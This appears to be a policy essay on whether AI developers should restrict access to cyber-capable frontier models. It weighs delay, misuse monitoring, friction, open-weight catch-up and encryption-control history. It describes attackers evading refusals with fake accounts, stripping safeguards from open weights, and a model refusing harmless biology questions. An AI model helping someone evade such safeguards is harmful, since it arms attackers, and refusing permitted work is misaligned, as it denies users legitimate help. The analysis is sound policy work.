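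Who should get a model depends on whether the aim is delay or monitoring. A developer seeking a head start should choose the few organisations whose repairs protect many others, because each further customer adds a chance of leaks and may add few repairs. A developer that wants to monitor misuse can admit almost anyone it can identify, up to the number its staff can supervise, because any misuser among them would be using a service that keeps records.

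Access for defenders has moved in this direction since April. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Security teams in general can apply to Anthropic's tiers, whereas Glasswing began with a list of chosen organisations. Anthropic has also opened Claude Mythos 5 to more customers for a narrower task. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could run the model inside Claude Security, a tool that scans the customer's own code and suggests patches.

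Monitoring can also remain useful after a company loses its head start. If a rival offers an equally capable closed model, each company can still look for misuse on its own service. Even after an open-weight model catches up, monitoring still covers misusers who stay with the hosted model because it is easier to use, if someone notices them.

Strict blocking can therefore work against monitoring. Each refusal may prevent some harm, but it also gives the user a reason to try a model that nobody monitors. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the older model. This does little to keep biologists on the service, whether or not they mean harm, though Anthropic could defend it as caution about dangerous knowledge.

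### The privacy objection

Monitoring means that a company stores its customers' work and may read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or with promises to the people they serve. OpenAI was promoting an alternative to Anthropic's policy, but a hospital or a bank could plainly have this problem. Logs of defenders' work may also describe flaws that they have not yet fixed, which anyone who stole the logs could exploit.

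Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the possibility of government access to retained data. It notes that Anthropic's 30-day retention period matches a period in a White House order under which developers can voluntarily share new models with the government before release. This is weak evidence, since sharing a model is different from sharing customers' conversations. But a government can demand records only if they exist, and Anthropic does keep data for longer when the law requires it.

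Anthropic first responded by limiting who can read retained conversations. It says its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything it must keep by law.

Many business customers did not find this enough. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from the retention requirement in September after they complained. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a 30-day minimum as the default in late November, so "Drops" is too strong. But eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work, while classifiers still check each request as it arrives.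 Anthropic intends to move these customers to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let them keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control.

These concessions are for organisations. Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans, so an independent researcher who gets Defense Access through a Pro subscription has to accept retention as well as identify themselves.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing gives customers more privacy. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage at OpenAI that only the customer can decrypt. When the systems find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but can't read the conversation. The customer can investigate the alert and choose whether to send OpenAI the evidence.

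This answers much of the privacy objection, but it also means OpenAI's reviewers can't read an alert to tell whether it is real, which is the step that made 50 flags manageable. They have to judge by the category, the severity and what they know about the customer, or ask to see more. Both an attacker and a bank that had promised its clients confidentiality would have good reason to refuse.

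## The case from friction: small obstacles stop opportunists

Friction can prevent misuse even if nobody monitors how the model is used, because someone who gives up at the ID check never becomes a customer. Many would-be misusers weigh effort, cost and risk, if only roughly. If enough of them give up easily, a small obstacle can prevent a lot of misuse, even if a determined actor would barely notice it.

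### Effort, risk and reward

The theory comes from criminology. In the early 1970s, researchers at Britain's Home Office found that whether young offenders ran away from training schools depended more on the school's regime than on their personalities or backgrounds. The researchers suspected the same was true of everyday crime, and one of them, Ronald Clarke, helped develop this idea into situational crime prevention. Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) defines the approach as changing the immediate setting of a specific kind of crime so that a wide range of offenders find it harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable; the approach does not try to reform the offenders themselves.

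In 1985, Clarke and Derek Cornish added the rational choice perspective, an account of how offenders make decisions. They borrowed from economics the idea that offenders weigh costs against benefits, but did not assume that offenders calculate carefully. In their account, offenders want ordinary things such as money, status and excitement, and choose quickly, with limited ability and patchy information. Clarke and Cornish also separated the decision to take up a kind of crime, which can take a long time, from the decision to commit a particular crime. Friction mainly affects the second decision, which they said is often quick and depends mostly on immediate circumstances.

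Clarke's *Opportunity Makes the Thief. Really? And So What?* (2012) describes how motorcycle thefts fell sharply after Germany began making motorcyclists wear helmets in 1980, with little sign that thieves had switched to cars or bicycles. A thief riding without a helmet was easy to spot. Anybody who planned ahead could have brought one, so many of the thefts were apparently unplanned.

His other example, steering locks, is less encouraging for AI developers. When England required them only on new cars, thieves moved to older ones, whereas Germany required them on every car, and thefts fell at once and stayed down. Anthropic and OpenAI can make their own models harder to misuse, but opportunists could switch to an open-weight model of similar ability.

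*Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) contrasts predatory offenders, who have skill and few scruples, with "mundane" offenders, who mostly obey the law and have something to lose. Predatory offenders are likely to respond only to effort, risk and reward, and with professionals the realistic aim is to reduce offending. Mundane offenders also respond when they lose their excuses.

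This division is by conscience, so it doesn't quite match the one between opportunists and determined actors; a mundane offender may fiddle expenses for years. But it helps explain why a vetting form might ask applicants to confirm that they have permission to test a system. A liar can easily tick the box, but a security tester who has ticked it and is later tempted to go beyond a contract can't claim to have misunderstood the rules.

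### What restriction puts in the way

The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* lists five groups of techniques: increasing effort, increasing risk, reducing rewards, reducing provocations and removing excuses. Restricted access relies mostly on the first three.

Identity checks take some effort to pass, but mainly they add risk for the misuser. Clarke cites Caller-ID in New Jersey, which seems to have cut obscene phone calls substantially by threatening the callers' anonymity. After a refusal, a misuser has to spend time rephrasing the request or breaking it into pieces. If a weaker model answers instead, as with Fable, the misuser also gets less for the effort.

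Someone who uses an open-weight model avoids the ID check and can remove the refusals, but then has to obtain the hardware and get the software working. The alternative is to find an illicit supplier who will run the model for them, which requires knowing where to look and trusting a criminal not to steal their money or keep records.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe says he thinks these obstacles worked for a while. He writes that attackers who wanted to use a frontier model had to keep setting up fake accounts and coax the model into helping, and that the developer's logs could later expose their methods and targets. He believes this burden helped limit attackers' use of AI agents for about nine months. He gives no count of attackers who were put off, so this is an informed impression, but he has no wish to defend the policy,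 since he opposes keeping frontier models from defenders.

### The cost of running a very large model

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a related argument about open-weight models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He says that to use an open model of that class, an attacker would need the weights, a harness (software that gives the model tools it can operate) and enough computing power to run the model.

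Lambert started from estimates that the leading models of the time had three to five trillion parameters. Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as Anthropic's Opus, so he guessed it was about twice as large and much less efficient to run. He estimated that a model with eight trillion parameters would need roughly 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. He warned readers not to treat these figures as fact, but the number of chips is plausible. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up eight terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 100 chips.

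Far more people could download such a model than could run it. Lambert concluded that releasing the weights would give the best attackers better tools but would not arm every teenager who has an internet connection.

The argument is a good one against the idea that every laptop could run a superhuman hacker, but only whoever runs the server has to cover the full cost. Split among 500 customers, $10,000 a day is $20 a day each. The model may not need to be so large, either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 Flash, a small open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, at 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of Lambert's figure. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's testers had the model combine two known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.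 The testers knew what to ask for, which an opportunist might not.

Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after Z.ai had released the full GLM-5.3 and a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had become known as "Black October". He largely keeps to his view that an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster, but he admits he is nervous about it. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit. This sort of friction doesn't depend on any developer's access policy, though a model that also writes convincing messages could reduce it.

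### Attempts and harm

An obstacle can stop most misusers without preventing most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. Of these, 800 are opportunists who would each cause one unit of harm, and 200 are determined actors who would each cause 20. Together they would cause 4,800 units. An obstacle that stops every opportunist but no determined actor prevents 80 per cent of the attempts but only 17 per cent of the harm. The developer could accurately report an 80 per cent fall in misuse even though most of the harm remained.

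Now suppose a better model lets each opportunist cause 10 units of harm, while the determined actors still cause 20 each. The total rises to 12,000 units, and stopping the opportunists removes 67 per cent of it. In general, if n opportunists cause h units each and m determined actors cause k units each, stopping the opportunists removes a fraction nh / (nh + mk) of the harm.

| Harm per opportunist | Harm from 800 opportunists | Harm from 200 determined actors | Share of harm removed by stopping every opportunist |
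|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 800 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 5 units | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 10 units | 8,000 | 4,000 | 67% |
| 20 units | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

The case for friction therefore gets stronger as models make novices more dangerous, but the share of harm it prevents depends on how far novices catch up with experts. If the better model also made the determined actors ten times as harmful, stopping the opportunists would again remove only 17 per cent of the harm, although that would be ten times as much harm as before.

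Opportunists who are stopped may do something else instead. If all 800 went back to older tools and caused one unit each, the obstacle would prevent 7,200 units instead of 8,000, or 60 per cent of the total. On the other hand, friction may slow determined actors without stopping them. If it prevented a tenth of their attacks in the original example, it would prevent 400 units, half as many as stopping every opportunist would.

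The proportions will vary from one crime to another, which is one reason Clarke insists on looking at specific crimes. Novices could write scam emails long before 2026, so denying them a frontier model changes little. Browser exploits used to require an expert, so a model that builds them gives novices much more help, and an obstacle to using that model prevents more harm.

### How friction wears away

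Friction tends to weaken once a capable open-weight model is available. Saxe dates the change to the June release of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model that many users considered as good as, or nearly as good as, the leading closed models. An attacker could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and compressed versions would need less hardware. He thought retraining it to accept any request would be trivial. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Only one person has to remove them, because everyone else can then download the altered copy.

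Saxe expects criminals to sell access to open models much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Their customers would need no chips and little skill. AI agents could also do much of the remaining setup, because an agent that can move through a company's network can probably install software and rent a server. An opportunist might then need little more than money and an introduction to a seller.

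Resilient Cyber's *Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem* takes up Saxe's argument and concludes that restricting American models now mainly pushes use out of sight. It argues that attackers already have equivalent capabilities and that the technical friction that held many of them back is gone. This overstates the case. Saxe was predicting a market, and GLM-5.2 had been out for only about a week when he wrote. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers were soon discussing on Russian-language forums how easily its refusals could be bypassed, but people who spend time on those forums have already overcome several of the obstacles that stop an opportunist.

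Defenders of restriction can reply that companies can renew the obstacles. Clarke describes the cloning of American mobile phones, which let criminals charge their calls to other people's accounts and cost up to $800 million in a single year. Phone companies eliminated the problem by changing their systems, and criminals did not move to the next most common phone fraud. AI developers can likewise replace a classifier that attackers have learned to avoid, require a hardware passkey instead of a password, or add new checks for access to each new model.

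Even a developer that publishes its weights can restrict access for a while. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave access only to selected security partners.

But the phone companies controlled their own networks, and nobody controls every copy of an open-weight model. Developers can add friction to each new model, but last year's capabilities keep getting easier to obtain. Businesses that host open models could also check their customers' identities, but unless nearly all of them did, misusers would switch to the ones that didn't, as the English car thieves switched to unprotected cars.

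Developers can also add too much friction. Cornish and Clarke agree with the psychologist Richard Wortley that heavy-handed controls can provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent, and add that even law-abiding people may see petty or unenforceable rules as a challenge. If a model refuses a programmer's harmless request, the programmer has a reason to learn how to get round refusals, and may well tell others.

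### When one attacker is enough

Adding up harm from many people makes little sense for a pathogen that only has to be released once, because what matters most is the chance that anyone succeeds at all.

Suppose 1,000 opportunists each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten determined groups each have a one in 20 chance. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.99999^1000 × 0.95^10), or 40.7 per cent. Stopping every opportunist lowers it to 40.1 per cent.

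If a model raised each opportunist's chance to one in 1,000, the probability would be 78 per cent, and stopping all the opportunists would again bring it down to 40.1 per cent. Friction would then be well worth having, but would leave a risk that no government could accept. Reducing that risk requires measures that work against the ten groups, such as finding them before they act or controlling the materials they need.

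Clarke would object that difficulty affects every offender. In 1997, he credited baggage screening with virtually eliminating aircraft hijackings, which opportunists are unlikely to commit. But 19 hijackers got past airport security on 11 September 2001 and killed almost 3,000 people.

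## The case that no restriction creates a lasting monopoly

Delay, monitoring and friction all depend on someone controlling who uses a capability, at least for a while. Critics of restriction reply that this control won't last. A lasting monopoly, meaning exclusive control of a given level of capability for years, would require every competitor to fail or hold back.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Later that month, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave five reasons to doubt that Chinese developers would fall behind if American companies stopped them from distilling American models. He was responding to people who argued that open-weight models stay close to closed ones only because of this distillation.

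### Why other developers keep up

American companies already try to stop distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide much of the reasoning their models write out before answering, because a rival could train on it, and Anthropic refuses customers in China. Kapoor points out that the gap between closed and open models hasn't grown as a result. So the defences have been too weak, though the gap might have shrunk further without them. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, so neither side can easily prove its case.

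The think tank CNAS takes the opposing view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It says American export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which Chinese developers try to make up for by smuggling chips, using hardware abroad and extracting capabilities from American models. If that is right, better enforcement might widen the gap even though earlier efforts did not.

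Kapoor thinks American observers underrate the Chinese companies' own work. He writes that these companies have made real improvements in training, and that cutting them off from American models might push them to make more. The second claim is a guess, but a committee that studied American encryption controls in 1996 worried about a similar effect.

A successful model also shows other developers what is possible. Kapoor compares this to the four-minute mile and says that once one developer has done something, others know it is worth pursuing and often manage it quickly. He cites reasoning models, where the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, and coding agents, where Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2. Restricting access does little to prevent this if the developer publicises the results. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April but announced what it could do, so its competitors knew what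 to aim for.

People can improve an existing model by retraining it, giving it more computing time for each task, or building a better harness around it. Kapoor warns that even a ban on new open-weight models would leave years of such improvements to come, including harnesses designed for cyberattacks. The security researcher Bruce Schneier goes further in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, saying that smaller, cheaper open models, sometimes working together, can match the performance of Mythos and Fable if people prompt them more cleverly. He offers no measurements there, so this is an expert's opinion. But if he is even partly right, a preparation window could close even if no one releases a new model.

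Kapoor's last and, in his view, most important reason is that nobody has a secret method. Developers understand the main techniques for training and running advanced models, and they can guess much of a competitor's plan from the jobs it and its suppliers advertise. Collecting the training data doesn't require new inventions. However, a developer that knows the method still has to pay for the chips, and Pilz and colleagues found that leading companies had become more secretive about the details.

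A perfect defence against distillation wouldn't stop a Chinese company from inventing a better training method, or affect models that people have already downloaded. Kapoor's reasons explain why competitors catch up soon, but they don't rule out a short delay. He accepts that restriction may gain a few months, and he wants governments to use that time to give defenders broad access to AI.

Events that summer were consistent with his forecast. Francis (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 a week after Anthropic put Fable back on public sale, and that Kimi K3 performed about as well as Fable on benchmarks.

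### Planning for a model on every desk

The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren reached a blunter conclusion two days before Kapoor. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit these capabilities to well-meaning users, and he agreed.

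Uren's evidence concerned fairly ordinary hacking. Independent testers compared Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in late January, with two closed models released one or two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Expert users were getting more out of open models. A hacker of questionable skill had used closed models to break into at least 14 companies, and Uren thought the hacker could by then have automated his work just as well with an open model on his own machine.

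He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and concludes that governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 running on their desktop computer. In his view, governments should worry less about strict safeguards and export bans, and more about improving security in government and business.

This advice is sensible as a long-term goal, but Uren doesn't say when everyone will have such a model. The date matters to a water company that needs two years to replace its control system. Kimi was weakest at finding and exploiting flaws, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

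In the same newsletter, Uren defends police operations whose effects also wear off. In May 2024, police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that criminals used to deliver malware, and it had returned by October. He doesn't consider such operations failures, because the criminals lose time and money rebuilding and become more suspicious of one another. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. A supporter of restriction could make the same argument for holding a model back for six months. But restricting a model takes a useful tool away from many legitimate users, whereas closing down a criminal service hardly affects them.

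### The weak claim and the strong claim

Critics of restriction may be claiming only that nobody can keep a given level of capability exclusive permanently, or they may be making the stronger claim that no delay is worth its drawbacks. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that six months of delay would prevent a great deal of harm.

Toner does this, and calls the temporary restriction she supports "precautionary friction". Anthropic's Logan Graham also accepted the weak claim in April, when he told WIRED that the world should prepare for these capabilities to be widely available within six, 12 or 24 months. Kapoor reads a later letter from Anthropic to US senators as more optimistic about control. By his account, the company argued that acting against distillation and better enforcing export controls would keep advanced capabilities from becoming broadly available.

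In *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, who study AI and security at Georgetown University, call controlling access a temporary solution and investing in defence the only long-term one. This is a weak form of the claim, because it leaves open whether the temporary solution is worth having.

Kapoor comes closer to the strong claim in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay written with his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made powerful models much cheaper to train, the controls would fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on them instead of preparing would suffer more.

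They also expect the controls to grow. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, they say, so a government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop adding controls.

But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run. They also think voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. Their main objection is to a permanent and expanding system of state control, and it applies less strongly to a company that withholds one model for six months.

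Their most useful evidence for the strong claim comes from older security tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders had better access to their own systems and benefited more. On this view, open access to a powerful bug-finding tool can make software safer without any period of restriction.

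The history is less reassuring about the transition. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, attackers briefly had a large advantage when malware first spread across the internet, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan think government action to improve security might have reduced the damage. Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can also help write the exploit and carry out the attack, so experience with fuzzers may not transfer fully.

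Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads gets less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing infrastructure. This could happen, but it isn't inevitable, since Project Glasswing combined restricted access with funding for repairs.

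In *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode, asks whether a specific restriction meaningfully reduces risk or mainly slows down people trying to make systems safer. Some restrictions could pass that test.

### Whether a moving lead is enough

One reply to the weak claim, based on the performance effect, is that defenders don't need a monopoly on any particular capability if they always have a better model than their attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases.

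Kapoor answers that many dangers, including cyberattacks, depend on a model's absolute capability. A better closed model helps only if someone uses it to find a flaw and someone fixes that flaw before an open model can exploit it.

The size of the lead may therefore matter less than what defenders do with it. If the open model can exploit 100 flaws, the newer model finds 95 of them in time, and owners install 80 per cent of the fixes, 24 flaws remain open. A model that finds 99 would leave about 21 open. Raising the installation rate to 95 per cent, with no improvement in the original model, would leave about 10.

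A lead is more useful against attacks in progress. A newer model that monitors a network might recognise an intruder who is using an older one and block the intrusion, even if the network's owner hasn't installed every patch. Kapoor's answer is weaker here, where the relative strength of the two models matters, than it is for pathogens or for old machines that nobody patches.

The reply also assumes that all defenders have the newer model. A hospital outside Glasswing might have had to defend itself with the same public tools as its attackers. The more tightly a developer restricts its best model, the fewer defenders benefit from its lead.

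### American export controls on encryption

The United States has tried before to slow the spread of software that it could not control permanently. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. After the Second World War, the government classed encryption products as munitions and controlled their export, because strong encryption abroad would make foreign communications harder to intercept.

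The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identified two main aims of US export controls on cryptography, which were to delay the spread and use of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence the products that companies developed. Senior intelligence officials already recognised that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run, but they still wanted the delay.

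The council's committee found that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary software. Critics cited a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but many were inconvenient separate programs. Some were also badly designed, including an Israeli product that let users set the minimum key length at zero characters.

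Friction probably explains part of the effect. The committee thought that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet, but most businesses wanted a convenient product from a company they trusted. The controls couldn't stop major powers, which had their own ciphers. The committee also saw a reason not to attribute the whole effect to the controls, since few people used encryption in the United States either, where the law did not restrict it.

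The controls made Americans less safe too. Because foreigners could download Netscape's web browser, the company limited the downloadable version to weak encryption. Americans could buy a stronger version in a box, but far more of them used the download. The controls generally limited exporters to 40-bit keys. In the summer of 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a key of that length in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. By January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had done the same in eight days with one $83,000 machine.

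Some of the weakness outlasted the policy because many websites continued to support "export-grade" encryption for years after companies had any reason to use it. According to *Imperfect forward secrecy*, attackers could force connections to use this weaker encryption on 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular on the web.

The National Research Council called widespread use of encryption "inevitable in the long run" but recommended loosening the controls gradually rather than abandoning them at once, keeping some to "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust. It also feared that strict controls would create foreign competitors. If foreign companies took over the market, it warned, the U.S. government would lose influence over encryption and find it harder to keep track of the technology.

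Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge that US export controls on encryption succeeded for forty of their fifty years. For much of that time, though, nearly all the buyers were governments and armed forces. Pressure on the controls grew much stronger in the 1990s, when businesses wanted encryption for internet trade. Open-source programmers around the world could add it to software without asking any company or government. Federal courts considered whether publishing the code was protected speech, and Congress considered bills to relax the rules.

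The government conceded in stages, allowing easier export of products with 40-bit keys in 1992 and 56-bit keys in 1998, by which time users wanted 128-bit keys. In September 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and the government relaxed them further that year after European countries removed their own controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the oversight that remained, including reviews before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

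Kapoor and Narayanan cite this history as a warning against extraordinary controls. It supports their view that such controls burden legitimate users and that software anyone can copy is hard to control. But it counts against the general form of the strong claim, because a committee that wanted the controls relaxed still thought further delay had some value.

Delay should be easier for AI than it was for encryption, because training a frontier model costs far more than most people could pay, while a single programmer, Philip Zimmermann, could write a strong encryption program. But frontier models already have a huge commercial market, and encryption controls lasted only about another decade once businesses wanted the product. The National Research Council found that the controls contained hardware reasonably well and software much less so, a difference that may also apply to AI chips and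 model weights. Encryption also mostly protects its users, so weakening it did more direct damage to defence than withholding a model that can attack as well as repair.

### When restriction reduces total harm

A simple model can show what the strong claim would need. It is original to this discussion, and its numbers are only illustrative.

If misuse under open access initially causes harm at a rate h, and that rate falls at a monthly rate a as people improve their defences, total harm over time is h/a. For example, if h is $10 million a month and a is 0.10, the total is $100 million.

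Now restrict the model for W months. During this time defences improve at rate b, which may be lower than a because fewer defenders have the model and fewer feel an urgent need to act. A share s of the harm continues, because some misusers get past the restriction or have another model. After W months everyone gets access, and the remaining harm falls at rate a. Total harm is then:

sh(1 − e^(−bW))/b + he^(−bW)/a

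Total harm under restriction minus h/a, the total under open access, is h(1 − e^(−bW))(s/b − 1/a). This difference is negative, so restriction reduces harm, exactly when s < b/a. The length of the restriction, W, affects the size of the difference but not its sign.

For example, if b is 0.05, future harm under open access would be $100 million at the start of the restriction, and improving defences would be reducing that by about $5 million a month. If s is 0.3, misusers cause $3 million of harm a month during the restriction, so waiting is worthwhile. If s is 0.7, they cause $7 million a month, and it would be better to open access and let defences improve faster.

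Over six months, total harm falls by 10 per cent in the first case and rises by 10 per cent in the second. The table keeps *a* at 0.10 and varies the rest.

| Rate at which defences improve during restriction (b) | Share of harm that continues (s) | Change in total harm after 6 months' restriction | Change after 24 months' restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | +6% | +19% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | −10% | −28% |
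| 0.05 | 0.7 | +10% | +28% |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | −14% | −27% |

Delay is less beneficial in this model than in the earlier example of a nine-month restriction, where harm continued at a steady rate and every month without it was a gain. In this model, harm fades as defences improve. If nobody prepares during the restriction, the same total harm starts later, and anything misusers do in the meantime adds to it.

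The argument from delay depends on b. Developers raise b by giving the model to the right defenders and helping them install fixes, and lower it by shutting out people who could have made repairs. A later rival release lengthens W, which helps only if s is already below b/a. Monitoring lowers s when it catches misusers before they do damage, and it could also raise b if developers warn potential victims about the attacks they see.

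Friction also lowers s, but only by the share of harm that opportunists would have caused. In the earlier example where stopping every opportunist prevented 17 per cent of the harm, s would be 0.83. If b were 0.05, six months of restriction would then increase total harm by about 17 per cent. In the example where stopping them prevented 67 per cent, s would be 0.33, and six months of restriction with the same b would reduce total harm by about 9 per cent.

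Kapoor's estimate that restriction buys only a few months therefore limits how much good it can do, but doesn't make it harmful. To support the strong claim in this model, a critic has to show that much of the harm continues anyway or that restriction slows defenders badly. Both may become more likely with time. As competitors release similar models, s rises, and once defenders have made the easy repairs, b may fall. A restriction that was useful in April might therefore be harmful by October, and the developer should lift it when s reaches b/a.

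The model leaves out the benefits of AI to people who aren't working on defence, which they lose without access. It treats harm today and harm in ten years as equally bad, and it assumes that defences eventually reduce harm to nearly zero, though some machines will never get a patch. It doesn't fit a single release of a pathogen, and it leaves out any new flaws that the next frontier model finds. It also treats s and b as independent, though one decision can change both. Admitting another thousand defenders should speed up repairs, but it also gives thieves another thousand accounts to steal.

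## How long until others have the same capability?

The benefit of restricting access to a model depends largely on how soon other developers catch up. In an early example of restriction, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and misleading news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

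By then someone else had released an equivalent. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built his own copy and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published their own. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so they collected similar text from the web. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI's exclusivity had lasted just over six months, and Leahy's decision not to publish had extended it by about ten weeks at most.

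Frontier models now cost far more to copy than GPT-2 did, yet the lag in 2026 is about the same.

### Measuring the lag

AISI gives open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks, matches each open model to a closed one that performs similarly, and counts the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. A technical person who knew little about security could solve eighteen of them, while eight would usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

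Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so its overall result matched that of Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for hacking.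 AISI therefore gives an overall lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

AISI trusts the narrow tasks more than the ranges, of which it has only a few. But the expert level, where frontier models differ most, has only eight tasks, so solving one more raises a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

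The open models were cheaper too, as one would expect given how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls.

| Models compared | Average cost of a task both always solved | Cost of a 100-million-token run on a range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | $85 and $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | $85 and $1.19 |

These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's actual costs would vary. Someone could run V4-Pro on a range 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would achieve little if the model kept stalling at the same step.

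The lag for hacking seems close to the lag for AI in general, which Epoch AI puts at about four months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that does similar work to AISI, tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likens the model's hacking abilities to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That makes the lag four months for hacking and six months overall.

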